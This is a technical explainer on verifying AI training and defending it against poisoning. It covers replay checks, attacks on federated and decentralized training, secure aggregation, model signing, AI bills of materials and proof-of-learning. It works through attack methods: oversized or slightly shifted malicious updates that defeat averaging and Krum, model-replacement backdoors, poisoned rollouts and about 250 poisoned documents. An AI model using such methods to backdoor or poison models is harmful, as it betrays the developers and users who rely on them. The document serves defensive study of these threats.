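To replay a segment, a reviewer starts from a saved checkpoint, trains on the next stretch of approved data with the approved code and settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two may not match exactly, because processors can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The reviewer therefore has to allow a small difference, and an attacker could hide a small change within it. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses similar checks to let a trainer prove that it trained a model, but later researchers found ways to forge records that passed.

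If a run has *S* segments, an attacker altered *m* of them, and the reviewer replays *k* chosen at random, the chance of repeating at least one altered segment is about

P = 1 − (1 − m/S)ᵏ

If a developer divided Olmo 3's 47 days of pretraining into 1,000 segments of a little over an hour each and replayed ten at random, the replay would cost about $23,000 at the project's reported costs. If someone had altered 250 segments, the sample would have a 94 percent chance of including at least one of them. That chance falls to about 10 percent with ten altered segments and 1 percent with one. Replay is therefore best at finding changes that continue through much of the run, such as altered mixture weights or a modified loss function. It is a poor way to find a single swapped checkpoint, which a hash check would catch with very little compute.

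The reviewer should choose the segments after the run, so that an insider can't behave honestly only during those. To catch reordered batches, the developer also has to fix the order in advance, for instance by generating it from a random number that two people contribute to. Otherwise an insider could try many orders and pick a harmful one, and the replay would still match. The replay would also match if the reviewer used the altered data or code, so the copies for the replay should come from storage that the people and agents running the training can't change.

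## Federated and decentralized training with untrusted participants

Replay and hash checks work when one organisation controls the machines and holds a clean copy of the data. Some developers instead train on computers that belong to other people, and may never see the data on them. A hostile participant doesn't have to break in, because every participant is expected to submit training data or changes to the model.

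### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning so that phones could train a shared model without uploading their owners' data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the participants. Each one trains it on local data and returns an update, which is the difference between its new weights and the ones it received. The server then adds the average update to the model:

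G_new = G + (1/m) Σ (L_i − G)

Here G is the shared model, L_i is participant *i*'s version and *m* is the number of participants in the round.

A real update contains a number for every weight, but one weight is enough to show the problem. Suppose nine honest participants send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which add up to 9. A tenth participant wants the average to be −5, so it sends

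10 × (−5) − 9 = −59

and the average becomes (9 − 59) / 10 = −5. The same method works for any other target. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single liar can do this to any weighted sum that gives every participant some weight. To hit the target exactly, the liar has to know what the others sent, but if its guess at their total is off by 1, the average is off by only 0.1.

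### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values. The coordinate median takes the middle value for each weight separately, which is 1.0 in the example. The trimmed mean drops the *f* largest and *f* smallest values for each weight and averages the rest, where *f* is the number of dishonest participants the server is designed to withstand. With *f* = 1, it drops −59 and 1.2, which leaves an average of 0.975.

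Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. For *n* participants, it gives update V_i the score

s(i) = Σ ‖V_i − V_j‖²

where the sum covers only the *n* − *f* − 2 updates nearest to V_i. The server adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the others. The guarantee requires *n* > 2*f* + 2. It also assumes that honest updates come from the same distribution and don't vary too much.

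With ten participants and *f* = 1, each score covers the seven nearest updates. An update of 1.0 scores 0.08, the honest outliers at 0.8 and 1.2 score 0.32, and the liar's −59 scores about 25,000. The score must leave out the farthest updates because two liars could otherwise cooperate. One would send a huge value to drag the average of all the updates far away, and the other would send a value at that average, which the server would then choose as the update closest to all the others.

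Krum uses only one participant's update, which wastes most of the honest participants' work, so many developers prefer MultiKrum, a variant that uses several low-scoring updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. Krum is also unsafe when different participants' updates can be wrong in different weights. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves this for every rule that adopts one participant's update whole.

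### Small deviations that pass

These rules are designed to limit the influence of values far from the rest, so liars can agree on a value that is only slightly wrong. Suppose seven of ten participants honestly send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and three liars all send 0.9. With *f* = 3, Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its five nearest neighbors and chooses the update with the lowest total. The liars' updates score 0.02 and the honest updates of 1.0 score 0.03, so Krum chooses 0.9. The error is small, but the liars can push in the same direction on every weight and in every round.

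*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that a malicious participant can ruin a model or plant a backdoor by submitting updates that differ slightly from the honest average. The attack benefits from a large number of weights. If a model has *d* weights and honest values for each vary with standard deviation σ, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2*d*σ². A malicious update that shifts every weight by *z*σ from the average is only about (1 + *z*²)*d*σ² from an honest update. When *z* is below 1, the malicious update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another.

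To defeat the trimmed mean, attackers try to make their value the median. If 24 of 50 participants are attackers, they need two honest participants to have values even farther from the average in the same direction. Baruch and colleagues calculate that the attackers can shift each weight by up to 1.75 standard deviations. That calculation treats all 50 participants as honest. Counting only the 26 honest ones gives about 1.4, which is still more than enough for the attack. The attackers can estimate the average and standard deviation from the data on their own machines.

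The experiments split the training of a small image classifier among 51 machines. Without an attack, the classifier was 59.6 percent accurate on CIFAR-10. In the sabotage test, about 20 percent of the machines shifted their weights by one standard deviation. In the backdoor test, 12 machines used much smaller shifts to plant a trigger of 5 by 5 bright pixels. The trimmed mean in the table is a variant that averages the values nearest the median. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select updates and then applies this trimmed mean to them.

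| Rule | Sabotage: share of accuracy lost | Backdoor: triggered images given the attacker's label | Backdoor: accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28 percent | 7.3 percent | 59.1 percent |
| Trimmed mean | 45 percent | 80.7 percent | 55.6 percent |
| Bulyan | 52 percent | 84.3 percent | 51.9 percent |
| Krum | 66 percent | 95.1 percent | 52.5 percent |

The plain average did best because it dilutes a small shift among all the honest updates, whereas the robust rules can apply it in full. But a single participant sending −59 still defeats the average. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know which rule is in use could use one machine for the crude attack and the rest for the subtle one.

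### Replacing the whole model

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used the weakness of averaging to plant backdoors. The attacker trains a complete backdoored model X and submits an enlarged update:

U = m × (X − G)

In a round with ten participants, an attacker who wants to replace the global model G with a model X multiplies the difference X − G by ten and submits the result as an update. Averaging the updates divides it by ten. Late in training, honest updates are small and partly cancel out, so the average is close to X − G, and adding it to G gives a model close to X.

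In tests, one attacker in one round could make the shared model give the attacker's chosen output on every input containing the trigger. The trigger could be a natural feature, such as a racing stripe that makes the model classify a car as a bird. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 attackers were enough for the backdoor to work half the time. Attackers who could poison only their training data needed 400 participants for the same result.

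The server can limit the damage by capping the size of each update, a defence called norm bounding. With a cap of 2 in the one-weight example, the liar can send nothing lower than −2, and the average falls only to 0.7 instead of −5. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that an attacker can include a defence in their own training objective, and their models got past detectors that compared the direction of each submitted model with the shared one. An attacker who stays under a size cap still moves the model less each round, so they need more rounds or more accomplices. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) points out that a backdoor planted by one participant may also fade as others continue training, and considers model replacement highly effective but less realistic.

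### How many participants an attacker can control

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that realistic production systems are much harder to poison than this line of research suggests. Scale is one reason to take the objection seriously. To control 20 percent of the participants, an attacker would need about ten machines in Baruch and colleagues' experiment, but 200,000 phones in a system with a million users.

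However, the eight attackers among 80,000 participants succeeded despite being only 0.01 percent of the total, because the server accepted greatly enlarged updates. A phone maker that caps the size of updates and has millions of users faces a much weaker threat than these experiments suggest. Ten hospitals training a shared model are in a different position, because one compromised hospital is 10 percent of the participants.

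Robust rules also cause problems when every participant is honest. Phones hold very different data, and someone who types in Welsh on a mostly English network will send an unusual update. Krum and the median tend to discard such updates along with the malicious ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that median-based rules greatly reduce the accuracy of complex models when participants' data differ, and they found that Krum made their attack stronger.

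There is less evidence on language models. *FedGraph* (2026) calls the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning underexplored. The server can also be the attacker, in which case no rule for combining updates helps participants, because the server applies it. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a malicious server plants backdoors in question-answering models without access to participants' data. LoRA adapters of rank 512 were harder to backdoor than adapters of rank 1,024 or fully trainable models.

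### Secure aggregation hides the liar too

An update can reveal the data used to compute it, much as an attacker in Duddu and colleagues' experiments reconstructed faces from gradients. Many federated systems therefore use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

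Suppose A, B and C have updates of 1, 2 and 3. A and B agree on 7, A and C on 4, and B and C on 12. A sends 1 + 7 + 4 = 12, B sends 2 − 7 + 12 = 7, and C sends 3 − 4 − 12 = −13. The total is still 6, but none of the three numbers reveals an update. (Real masks are far larger than these.)

If C uses −59 instead of 3, the server receives −75, which looks no more suspicious than −13. The median of the masked numbers is meaningless, and so are the distances that Krum needs. Because the masks that keep participants' updates private also prevent the server from inspecting them, it can't trace the problem to C even if the finished model malfunctions.

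Cryptography can partly solve this problem. A participant can attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The statement might be that the update is no larger than the cap. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that practical systems keep the statements simple to limit the computing power participants need.

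A size limit would exclude −59 but not a small coordinated shift. *Armadillo* (2025), a secure aggregation protocol that checks inputs, guarantees that a corrupted participant's input comes from the allowed set, but the participant can choose any value in that set. To catch small shifts, the server has to compare updates with one another, which is harder when it can't see them. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) is one attempt to combine secure aggregation with resistance to malicious updates.

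The server could also mask updates within groups and compare the group totals. With 100 participants in ten groups, four dishonest participants could corrupt at most four totals, so the median would still fall within the range of the honest totals. The server would learn more about each person, because it would see sums over ten people instead of 100.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) addresses the case where participants don't trust the server. The server publishes a proof that it compared the updates, excluded those that failed a threshold and averaged the rest correctly. The proof hides who was rejected and how many, so an attacker can't use the published result to learn how close to the threshold they can go. This protects participants from a server that cheats in the averaging, but it doesn't show that the accepted updates came from honest participants.

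### Paying strangers to generate training attempts

Decentralized training of language models usually aims instead to pool computing power that no single participant has, often using public training data. Participants may be volunteers or may earn cryptocurrency, and those who are paid have a reason to claim payment for work they haven't done.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning with help from anyone who had suitable hardware. Outside workers downloaded the current model and generated rollouts, which are the model's attempts at mathematics and coding tasks. Trusted validators checked the rollouts, and a trusted cluster used the accepted ones to update the weights. The outside workers did about 4.5 times as much computing as the training cluster but never sent weight updates.

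A worker can save money by using a smaller model than the assigned one. To detect this, the organisers required a fingerprint of the model's internal activity for every 32 tokens. A validator runs the finished text through the assigned model and compares the results with the worker's fingerprints. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the validator can process all the tokens at once. Validators check only a random sample of rollouts, but workers don't know which ones, and a worker that fails a check loses its place.

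Other checks cover other ways to cheat:

| Possible cheat | Check |
|---|---|
| Write the text with a small model, then fingerprint it with the correct one | Too many tokens that the correct model considers improbable |
| Stop early to save computing time | The text must reach the length limit or end where the model gave the end marker a probability above 0.1 |
| Choose easy tasks | The worker's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions determine the tasks |
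| Report an absurd reward | The value must fall within set limits |

The last check would miss some false rewards. Workers ran the generated code on their own machines and reported the rewards. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, before a penalty for missing the target length, so a worker could have claimed 1 for a wrong answer and stayed within the limits. Jaghouar and colleagues don't list rerunning the grader among the validators' checks. They describe penalties for cheating but don't report how many workers they caught, so the run shows that the system can work but not how well it resists attack.

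A worker might also plant text, such as a sentence praising a company, in a rollout that solves the problem correctly. If the grader checks only the answer, the rollout still earns its reward, and training makes all of it more likely, including the advertisement. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) reports the first attacks on decentralized training with GRPO, the algorithm that INTELLECT-2 used. In the decentralized version, participants exchange their rollouts for each task. GRPO has no preference labels for an attacker to swap, as Sanderson and colleagues point out, but an attacker can submit malicious rollouts instead. The defences in *Hail to the Thief* stopped up to 100 percent of the attacks that planted content. They couldn't stop participants from slowing the run with needlessly long answers, because honest answers can be long too.

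### Letting strangers change the weights

In pretraining, participants usually do send weight updates. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced Gauntlet, a system for scoring those updates, and used it to train a model with 1.2 billion weights. Anyone could join without approval. A validator tests an update Δ on a small batch of data D:

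score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the current model, L is its loss, and β sets the size of the trial step. A positive score means the update improved the model's predictions. Because single scores are noisy, Gauntlet ranks participants against one another over many rounds and uses updates only from the top group.

Updates were public before a round closed, so a participant could copy someone else's. A participant could also register twice and submit the same work under both names. Gauntlet therefore assigns data to each participant. An update trained on the assigned data should improve the model more on that data than on a random sample, and a copied update should not. The payment formula squares each score to discourage people from splitting their hardware among several accounts. In a simplified version, one account with a score of 10 earns 100 units, while ten accounts with a score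 of 1 each earn 10 units in total.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of Gauntlet in training a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It reports at least 70 participants over the whole run, each expected to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 processors. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates at each step, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them. A cap of 20 participants per step explains part of the difference, but the system also rejected submissions that failed checks, looked poor or seemed to be copies. These figures don't separate fraud from faulty equipment, so they can't show how common cheating was.

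### What the loss test misses

Gauntlet's score measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, and a backdoor doesn't have to make those predictions worse. A participant could train properly on the assigned data, add poisoned documents and still earn a good score. Gauntlet doesn't check that participants followed a prescribed calculation, and participants in the 1.2-billion-weight run were encouraged to train on extra data. Lidin and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the system was still vulnerable to malicious behaviour that the scoring doesn't detect.

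This is a practical concern because a backdoor can require little poisoned data. In each round of Covenant-72B, a participant trained for 30 steps, with 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 11.8 million tokens in total. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents would make up only 3.6 percent of that. Poison concentrated in a few steps was less effective in their experiments, but an attacker could spread it over many rounds. Covenant-72B rescaled unusually large updates before averaging them, which limits model replacement but does not stop a poisoned update of normal size. Neither Gauntlet paper reports an attempt to plant a backdoor, so it is unknown whether one would survive the averaging and compression.

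The validator is also a point of trust. In the 2025 run, the validator with the most tokens at stake chose which participants' updates to use and told newcomers where to download the current model. Staking is meant to make dishonesty expensive, but *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a study of the blockchain behind both runs, found that stake strongly predicted earnings across the blockchain's projects, while performance did so only weakly. A threat model for such a run should therefore list the main validator as a party that can change the model, even though anyone can join as a participant.

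Some projects split the model so that each participant holds only a few layers and passes intermediate results, called activations, to the next participant. This lets people with smaller machines take part, but a participant can corrupt the activations instead of the update. *SENTINEL* (2026) points out that defences that compare updates don't cover this case, and checks the values passed between participants instead.

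## Signatures, provenance records and bills of materials

A buyer usually can't inspect the training data or rerun the training, and has only the finished files and whatever evidence the developer supplies. That evidence may support any of four claims, which are easy to confuse.

| Claim | What supports it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The file is unchanged | A hash | The file was already bad when someone computed the hash |
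| A particular party released it | A digital signature | The party was careless or dishonest, or someone else used its credentials |
| It came from these inputs through this process | A signed attestation of each step | The inputs contained poison, or the signer lied |
| It is free of poison | No existing tool | |

The first two malicious Ultralytics releases carried valid signed attestations because the attacker had made the project's official build process produce the malware. Checking the attestations would have confirmed which process built the files, but not whether they were safe.

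### One model from dataset to download

Suppose a laboratory collects 100,000 letters that patients wrote to hospitals, trains a model to sort them by urgency and publishes the model. A hospital then downloads it.

The laboratory starts by hashing each letter, and then hashes the list of hashes:

H = h(h(x₁), h(x₂), …, h(xₙ))

Here *h* is the hash function and each *x* is a letter. Changing a single letter changes its hash and therefore H, so one short code identifies the whole dataset. The laboratory also keeps the list so it can tell which letter changed.

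Next, the pipeline removes patients' names and duplicate letters. For each step, it records the script's version and the hashes of the data before and after. The output hash of one step should match the input hash of the next, so if an insider edits letters between steps, the hashes won't match. The NSA recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the new version.

The in-toto framework provides a format for such signed records. It also lets the laboratory specify in advance who may carry out each step and the order of the steps. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) explains that a verifier can then detect a step that was skipped or performed by the wrong party.

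The third record is an attestation of the training job. If the training script writes it, anyone who can change the script can falsify it. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a platform that runs the job for the developer. The developer submits a dataset, a model and settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto record and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM).

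Producing the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The restrictions on developers are a bigger drawback than the added time. They can't run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record. The prototype supports only simple prediction tasks in TensorFlow. Most language model developers write their own training code, so they would have to give up a lot of flexibility to use such a system. Everyone also has to trust the platform, and anyone who stole its signing key could sign false records.

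SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of increasingly strict requirements for records of how software was built. The lowest level requires only that a record exist. Higher levels require the build service to sign the record and prevent the service's users from forging it. Spoczynski and colleagues report that some developers have begun to apply SLSA to model fine-tuning. The record of a training job is harder to check than that of an ordinary build, because repeating the job is expensive and may not produce exactly the same weights.

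### Signing and checking the weights

A laboratory can sign its model with Model Signing, software from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. OpenSSF released version 1.0 in April 2025 and a specification in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software lists every file in the model with its hash, then signs the whole list, so one signature can cover the weights, settings and tokenizer. If someone edited a listed chat template to add a hidden instruction, signature verification would fail even though the weights were unchanged.

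Signing normally requires a private key that the laboratory must protect for years. Model Signing also works with Sigstore, a service that removes the need for a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the training job proves its identity through a login service and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log that accepts additions but no edits.

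The certificate soon expires, but people can still use the log entry to verify the signature later. The log also helps the laboratory catch an insider who signs an unapproved model in its name, if somebody monitors it. The log stores its entries in a tree of hashes, so proving that one of *n* entries is present takes only about log₂(*n*) hashes, or 30 for a billion entries.

The hospital has to check the model before loading it, because some model files run code as they load. It recomputes the hashes, compares them with the signed list and checks the signature. It must also specify whose signature it expects. The people who imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed their files under their own account, and the signature would have been valid for that account.

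If the check passes, the hospital knows that the files are the ones the laboratory signed. To learn anything about the letters, it also needs to obtain and check the earlier records. Model Signing has an optional section for notes, but fields for training data sources were only planned when the specification was published. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif identifies the same gap in Sigstore.

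Few publishers signed anything before Model Signing existed. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face Deep Learning Model Registry* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21 percent. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face supported signed changes but had no stated policy on them. Neither study shows how many publishers use Model Signing.

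### What a hash of web data can show

Hashes catch split-view poisoning because the changed page no longer matches the recorded hash, but they don't catch data that was poisoned before it was hashed. A malicious Wikipedia edit timed to land in a snapshot is part of the published file, so every later download matches the snapshot's hash. A bad answer that a vendor's worker wrote before delivery also passes the check.

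Even when hash checks catch poisoned data, they can discard an amount of good data out of proportion to the threat. Suppose an attacker had replaced 0.01 percent of the 2.9 million Conceptual Captions images still online in 2023, or 290 images. Strict checking would have removed all 290, along with about 6,200 harmless images for each poisoned one.

A curator could avoid this problem by distributing copies of the images instead of links, if copyright and storage limits permit. Everyone would then train on the files that the curator hashed, including any that were already poisoned.

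A general web crawl has no curated original to hash, so the NSA suggests checking whether sources agree, for example by accepting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the trainer would lose most rare material. The NSA advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't vet it properly.

A trainer can still hash its own copy of a crawl on arrival, which identifies exactly what went into the model.

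### What a bill of materials contains

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that companies use to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX.

CycloneDX treats a model as a component with a name, version, supplier, licence and hashes. An attached model card can describe the model's task, network design, datasets, test results and limitations. SPDX 3 describes models and datasets as separate packages and can connect them with a "trained on" relationship. Its model fields cover settings, limitations and training, and its dataset fields cover the data's collection, processing, size and any known bias.

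*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) gives a template in the style of CycloneDX. This is a shortened version of its entry for a model that predicts cancer risk:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type | ai-model |
| Name | XGBoost_Cancer_Predictor |
| Version | 1.4.2 |
| Hash (SHA-256) | 27e52e8e… |
| Training data source | Cancer Registry Dataset v5, followed by an identifier |

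The entry has a hash for the model but only a name and identifier for the dataset. A buyer could use it to confirm that they had the right model, but not to check whether a copy of the registry data was the one used in training. The entry also doesn't use CycloneDX's term for this type of component, "machine-learning-model", so software that enforces the format strictly would reject it.

NCSC-NZ and its partner agencies now tell organisations to "require and maintain" an AIBOM and a software bill of materials, or equivalent documents. The Coalition for Secure AI wants records of data sources to cover validation and fine-tuning data as well as the main training set. This guidance is not law, but the European Union's AI Act does impose documentation duties, and Vandendriessche and colleagues propose using AIBOMs to help meet them.

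### How complete the records are

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports the largest measurement so far. The study used an OWASP tool to generate AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, and to score each AIBOM for completeness.

The average score was 54.31 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.7. These scores are inflated, because every AIBOM earned 20 points for four fields that identify the document itself, such as its format and serial number.

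| Information | Share of AIBOMs that included it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14 percent |
| Link to a source code repository | 58.70 percent |
| Datasets | 39.35 percent |
| Training settings | 25.40 percent |
| Technical limitations | 16.74 percent |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50 percent |
| Description with real content | 0.22 percent |

Almost every AIBOM had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions were more than a placeholder. A buyer who checks only whether the field is filled in would therefore mistake placeholders for real descriptions.

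The tool may have caused some of the gaps. The fields for intended use and information about training were empty in all 97,940 AIBOMs, which suggests the tool failed to extract some of what publishers had written. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's methods may have affected which fields appeared. They also generated all the AIBOMs themselves, so the study measures how much information publishers make available, not how many publishers supply an AIBOM.

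### Proving that training happened as described

A developer can sign a false AIBOM, so researchers have looked for evidence that would let an outsider check the developer's account of training.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted to let a developer prove that it had done the work of training a model, for example in a dispute over a stolen copy. The developer saves checkpoints along with a record of the data used between them. A verifier repeats some of the steps and accepts one if

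d(W, W′) < δ

where *W* is the saved checkpoint, *W′* is the verifier's result and *d* measures the distance between them. The tolerance δ allows for the same small hardware differences that affect any replay.

A thief can exploit the tolerance, δ, to forge checkpoints. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the thief has a finished model whose weights are at a distance of 10 from some starting point. The thief invents 24 checkpoints along the straight line between them, so that each step covers 0.4, then alters the training data so that training on it barely moves the weights. A verifier who retrains from any checkpoint ends up almost where it began, within 0.5 of the next checkpoint, and accepts the step.

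This attack by Zhang and colleagues fails if the verifier checks shorter stretches of training with a smaller tolerance. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found attacks that need less computation and work across different settings. One weakness is that the verifier saves time by repeating only the training steps that changed the weights most, so a forger can influence which steps it checks. They concluded that provably secure proof-of-learning would require a better theoretical understanding of how neural networks train. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to such attacks as unsolved.

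These attacks matter for ownership disputes. Against poisoning, the defense has a simpler limitation, because a developer who honestly trained on poisoned data would still have a valid proof.

### Proving which data went in

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a harder goal, called proof-of-training-data. The developer must prove to a verifier that a model came from a particular dataset, and the proof must hold up even if the developer is willing to use more computing power on a forgery than on the original training. The developer hands over the data, code and checkpoints, and must fix the starting weights and data order in a way that it can't manipulate. This blocks forgeries that depend on choosing convenient starting weights or a convenient data order.

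One of the tests relies on the fact that a model briefly memorises what it has just seen. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the memorisation score is

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d

This score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document. If the developer invented a checkpoint or skipped some of the data, the jump will be missing.

The verifier can estimate how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. By definition, 10 percent of unseen documents have jumps in the lowest tenth for unseen documents. Far fewer of the documents that the model trained on should have jumps that small. If 4 percent of the claimed documents do, the developer skipped at most about 4/10, or 40 percent, of them.

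The tests can add as little as 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training. The experiments used GPT-2 and models from the Pythia family, including one with 1 billion weights. The verifier has to see the data and weights, which many companies would refuse to share.

The method is poorly suited to detecting small amounts of poison. Choi and colleagues write that an efficient verifier is nearly certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few items. The memorisation test checks for missing documents, so if a developer trained on everything it declared and secretly added 250 poisoned documents, the declared documents would still show the expected jumps. Repeating the relevant part of the training could expose the addition, but the verifier has the resources to repeat only a small fraction.

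### Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to read or alter. The hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the result, so an outsider can check which program ran. Unlike AIBoMGen, this approach doesn't require everyone to trust the company that runs the machines.

Atlas combines this hardware with signed records and a version of Sigstore's log. Each record includes the hash of the previous stage's record, so a verifier can trace a model back through its history. Atlas added less than 8 percent overhead to training in tests that fine-tuned the older language model BERT and versions of a search-ranking program built on Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B. Spoczynski and colleagues, who work at Intel and used its hardware, describe these tests as preliminary. They also cite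 a system that fine-tuned models like Llama 2 in protected environments with less than 10 percent overhead.

Developers train large models mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), and support for attesting to what runs on GPUs was still lacking when the Atlas paper appeared. Atlas also doesn't cover physical attacks on the hardware or attacks through side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly found side-channel weaknesses in Intel's protected environments.

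A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove the need for special hardware. The developer would prove mathematically that a training procedure, applied to a dataset with a given hash, produced the model, and the verifier wouldn't need to see the data or the weights. In 2023, however, Choi and colleagues considered existing cryptographic methods for verifying training impractically slow, and Fang and colleagues attributed the lack of progress to the difficulty of expressing training in a form suited to such proofs.

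| Method | What the verifier relies on | Reported cost | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | A forger can't hide within the tolerance | Repeating selected steps | Small image classifiers |
| Proof-of-training-data | Tests that have caught known attacks but carry no guarantee | From 1.3 percent of training compute | GPT-2 and Pythia, including a 1-billion-weight model |
| Trusted hardware, in Atlas | The chip and its maker | Under 8 percent for fine-tuning | BERT and rankers built on 2-billion-weight models |
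| Zero-knowledge proof | Cryptographic assumptions | Impractically slow, as of 2023 | No large language model |

Even a perfect version of any of these methods would confirm only that the developer described the training accurately. Vandendriessche and colleagues state that a valid but poisoned dataset would pass through their platform undetected.

### Why incomplete records can still be useful

Most provenance records are self-declared, which is a reasonable objection to relying on them. A developer can dishonestly leave out a dataset, or may not know what a supplier did. For web data, no developer can fully account for who wrote each page and whether they meant well.

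Pretraining datasets are large, but a developer could still list every document with its address and download date, even if it knew nothing about the author. If the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be about 5.5 billion of them. Their hashes, at 32 bytes each, would take 176 gigabytes, less than 1 percent of the space the text needs.

Such a list is most useful after an incident. Suppose a researcher discovers that 250 pages on one website contained a trigger. A developer with a full list can find out which of its models trained on those pages. If the developer also recorded the data order, it can find the last checkpoint saved before the model trained on the first bad page. Without the list, it would have to test every model for a backdoor or retrain models that may be fine. Companies that fine-tuned an affected model could search their own AIBOMs for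 its name and version.

Signed records help even when the signer is dishonest, because they link any false statement to its signer. A buyer can then use the record in a contract dispute if the contract required accurate disclosure.

Recalling models trained on poisoned data doesn't work well yet on public model sites. In Erfan and colleagues' sample, 61 percent of models had AIBOMs that named no datasets, so a search for a poisoned dataset would miss any affected models in that group. Tracing a model through several companies also requires each company's AIBOM to link to the previous one, and Vandendriessche and colleagues leave automatic linking to future work. A developer has to create the record during training because a poisoned page's owner may change or delete the page before anyone reports it.

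## A worked threat model for one fine-tuned model

Even a developer with complete records has to decide which supplier to check first. This example uses an invented company that turns an open-weight base model into a coding assistant. Numbers marked (A) are assumptions, and any result calculated from them is no more reliable than those assumptions.

The company first continues the base model's pretraining on 2 million scraped pages about programming (A). It then fine-tunes the model on 50,000 examples from a vendor (A) and 200,000 synthetic examples (A), which it generates with another company's paid model. At the vendor, 200 workers write 250 examples each (A). Training runs on a rented cluster, and the job installs the newest versions of its public packages once a day (A). The company mainly wants to keep insecure code out of customers' programs and prevent theft of its credentials.

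| Input | Who controls it first | Trust boundary | What the company can check there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its developer and the hosting site | Download | Version, hashes, file format, scripts |
| Scraped pages | Site owners, and anyone who can post on their sites | Crawl | The text, but not who wrote it |
| Vendor examples | Workers, reviewers and the vendor | Upload to the company's storage | Each example, if it pays for the time |
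| Synthetic examples | The owner of the teacher model | The paid service's replies | The replies, but not the teacher |
| Packages | Maintainers and PyPI | Installation | Hashes and release dates |
| Cluster | The provider's administrators | Copying data to rented storage | Hashes of stored files |

### What each path requires

The next table combines published results with assumed repair costs.

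| Entry point | Access needed | Amount to change | Chance of surviving | Chance of detection | Cost of undoing (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped pages | A web browser | About 250 documents | 0.13 percent per page tried | Low | $60,000 |
| Vendor examples | A job at the vendor | About 100 examples | High | About 10 percent with a small audit | $20,000 |
| Synthetic examples | Control of the teacher or its training data | About 100 examples | At most 1.1 percent of answers carry ordinary poison | Low | $30,000 |
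| Base model | An upload that the company chooses, or a job at the developer | The weights or a script | High | Low for weights | $100,000 |
| Packages | A maintainer's credentials | One release | Certain once installed | High, but often too late | $80,000 |
| Cluster | A stolen password or an exposed interface | One file | High | High if the company checks hashes | $80,000 |

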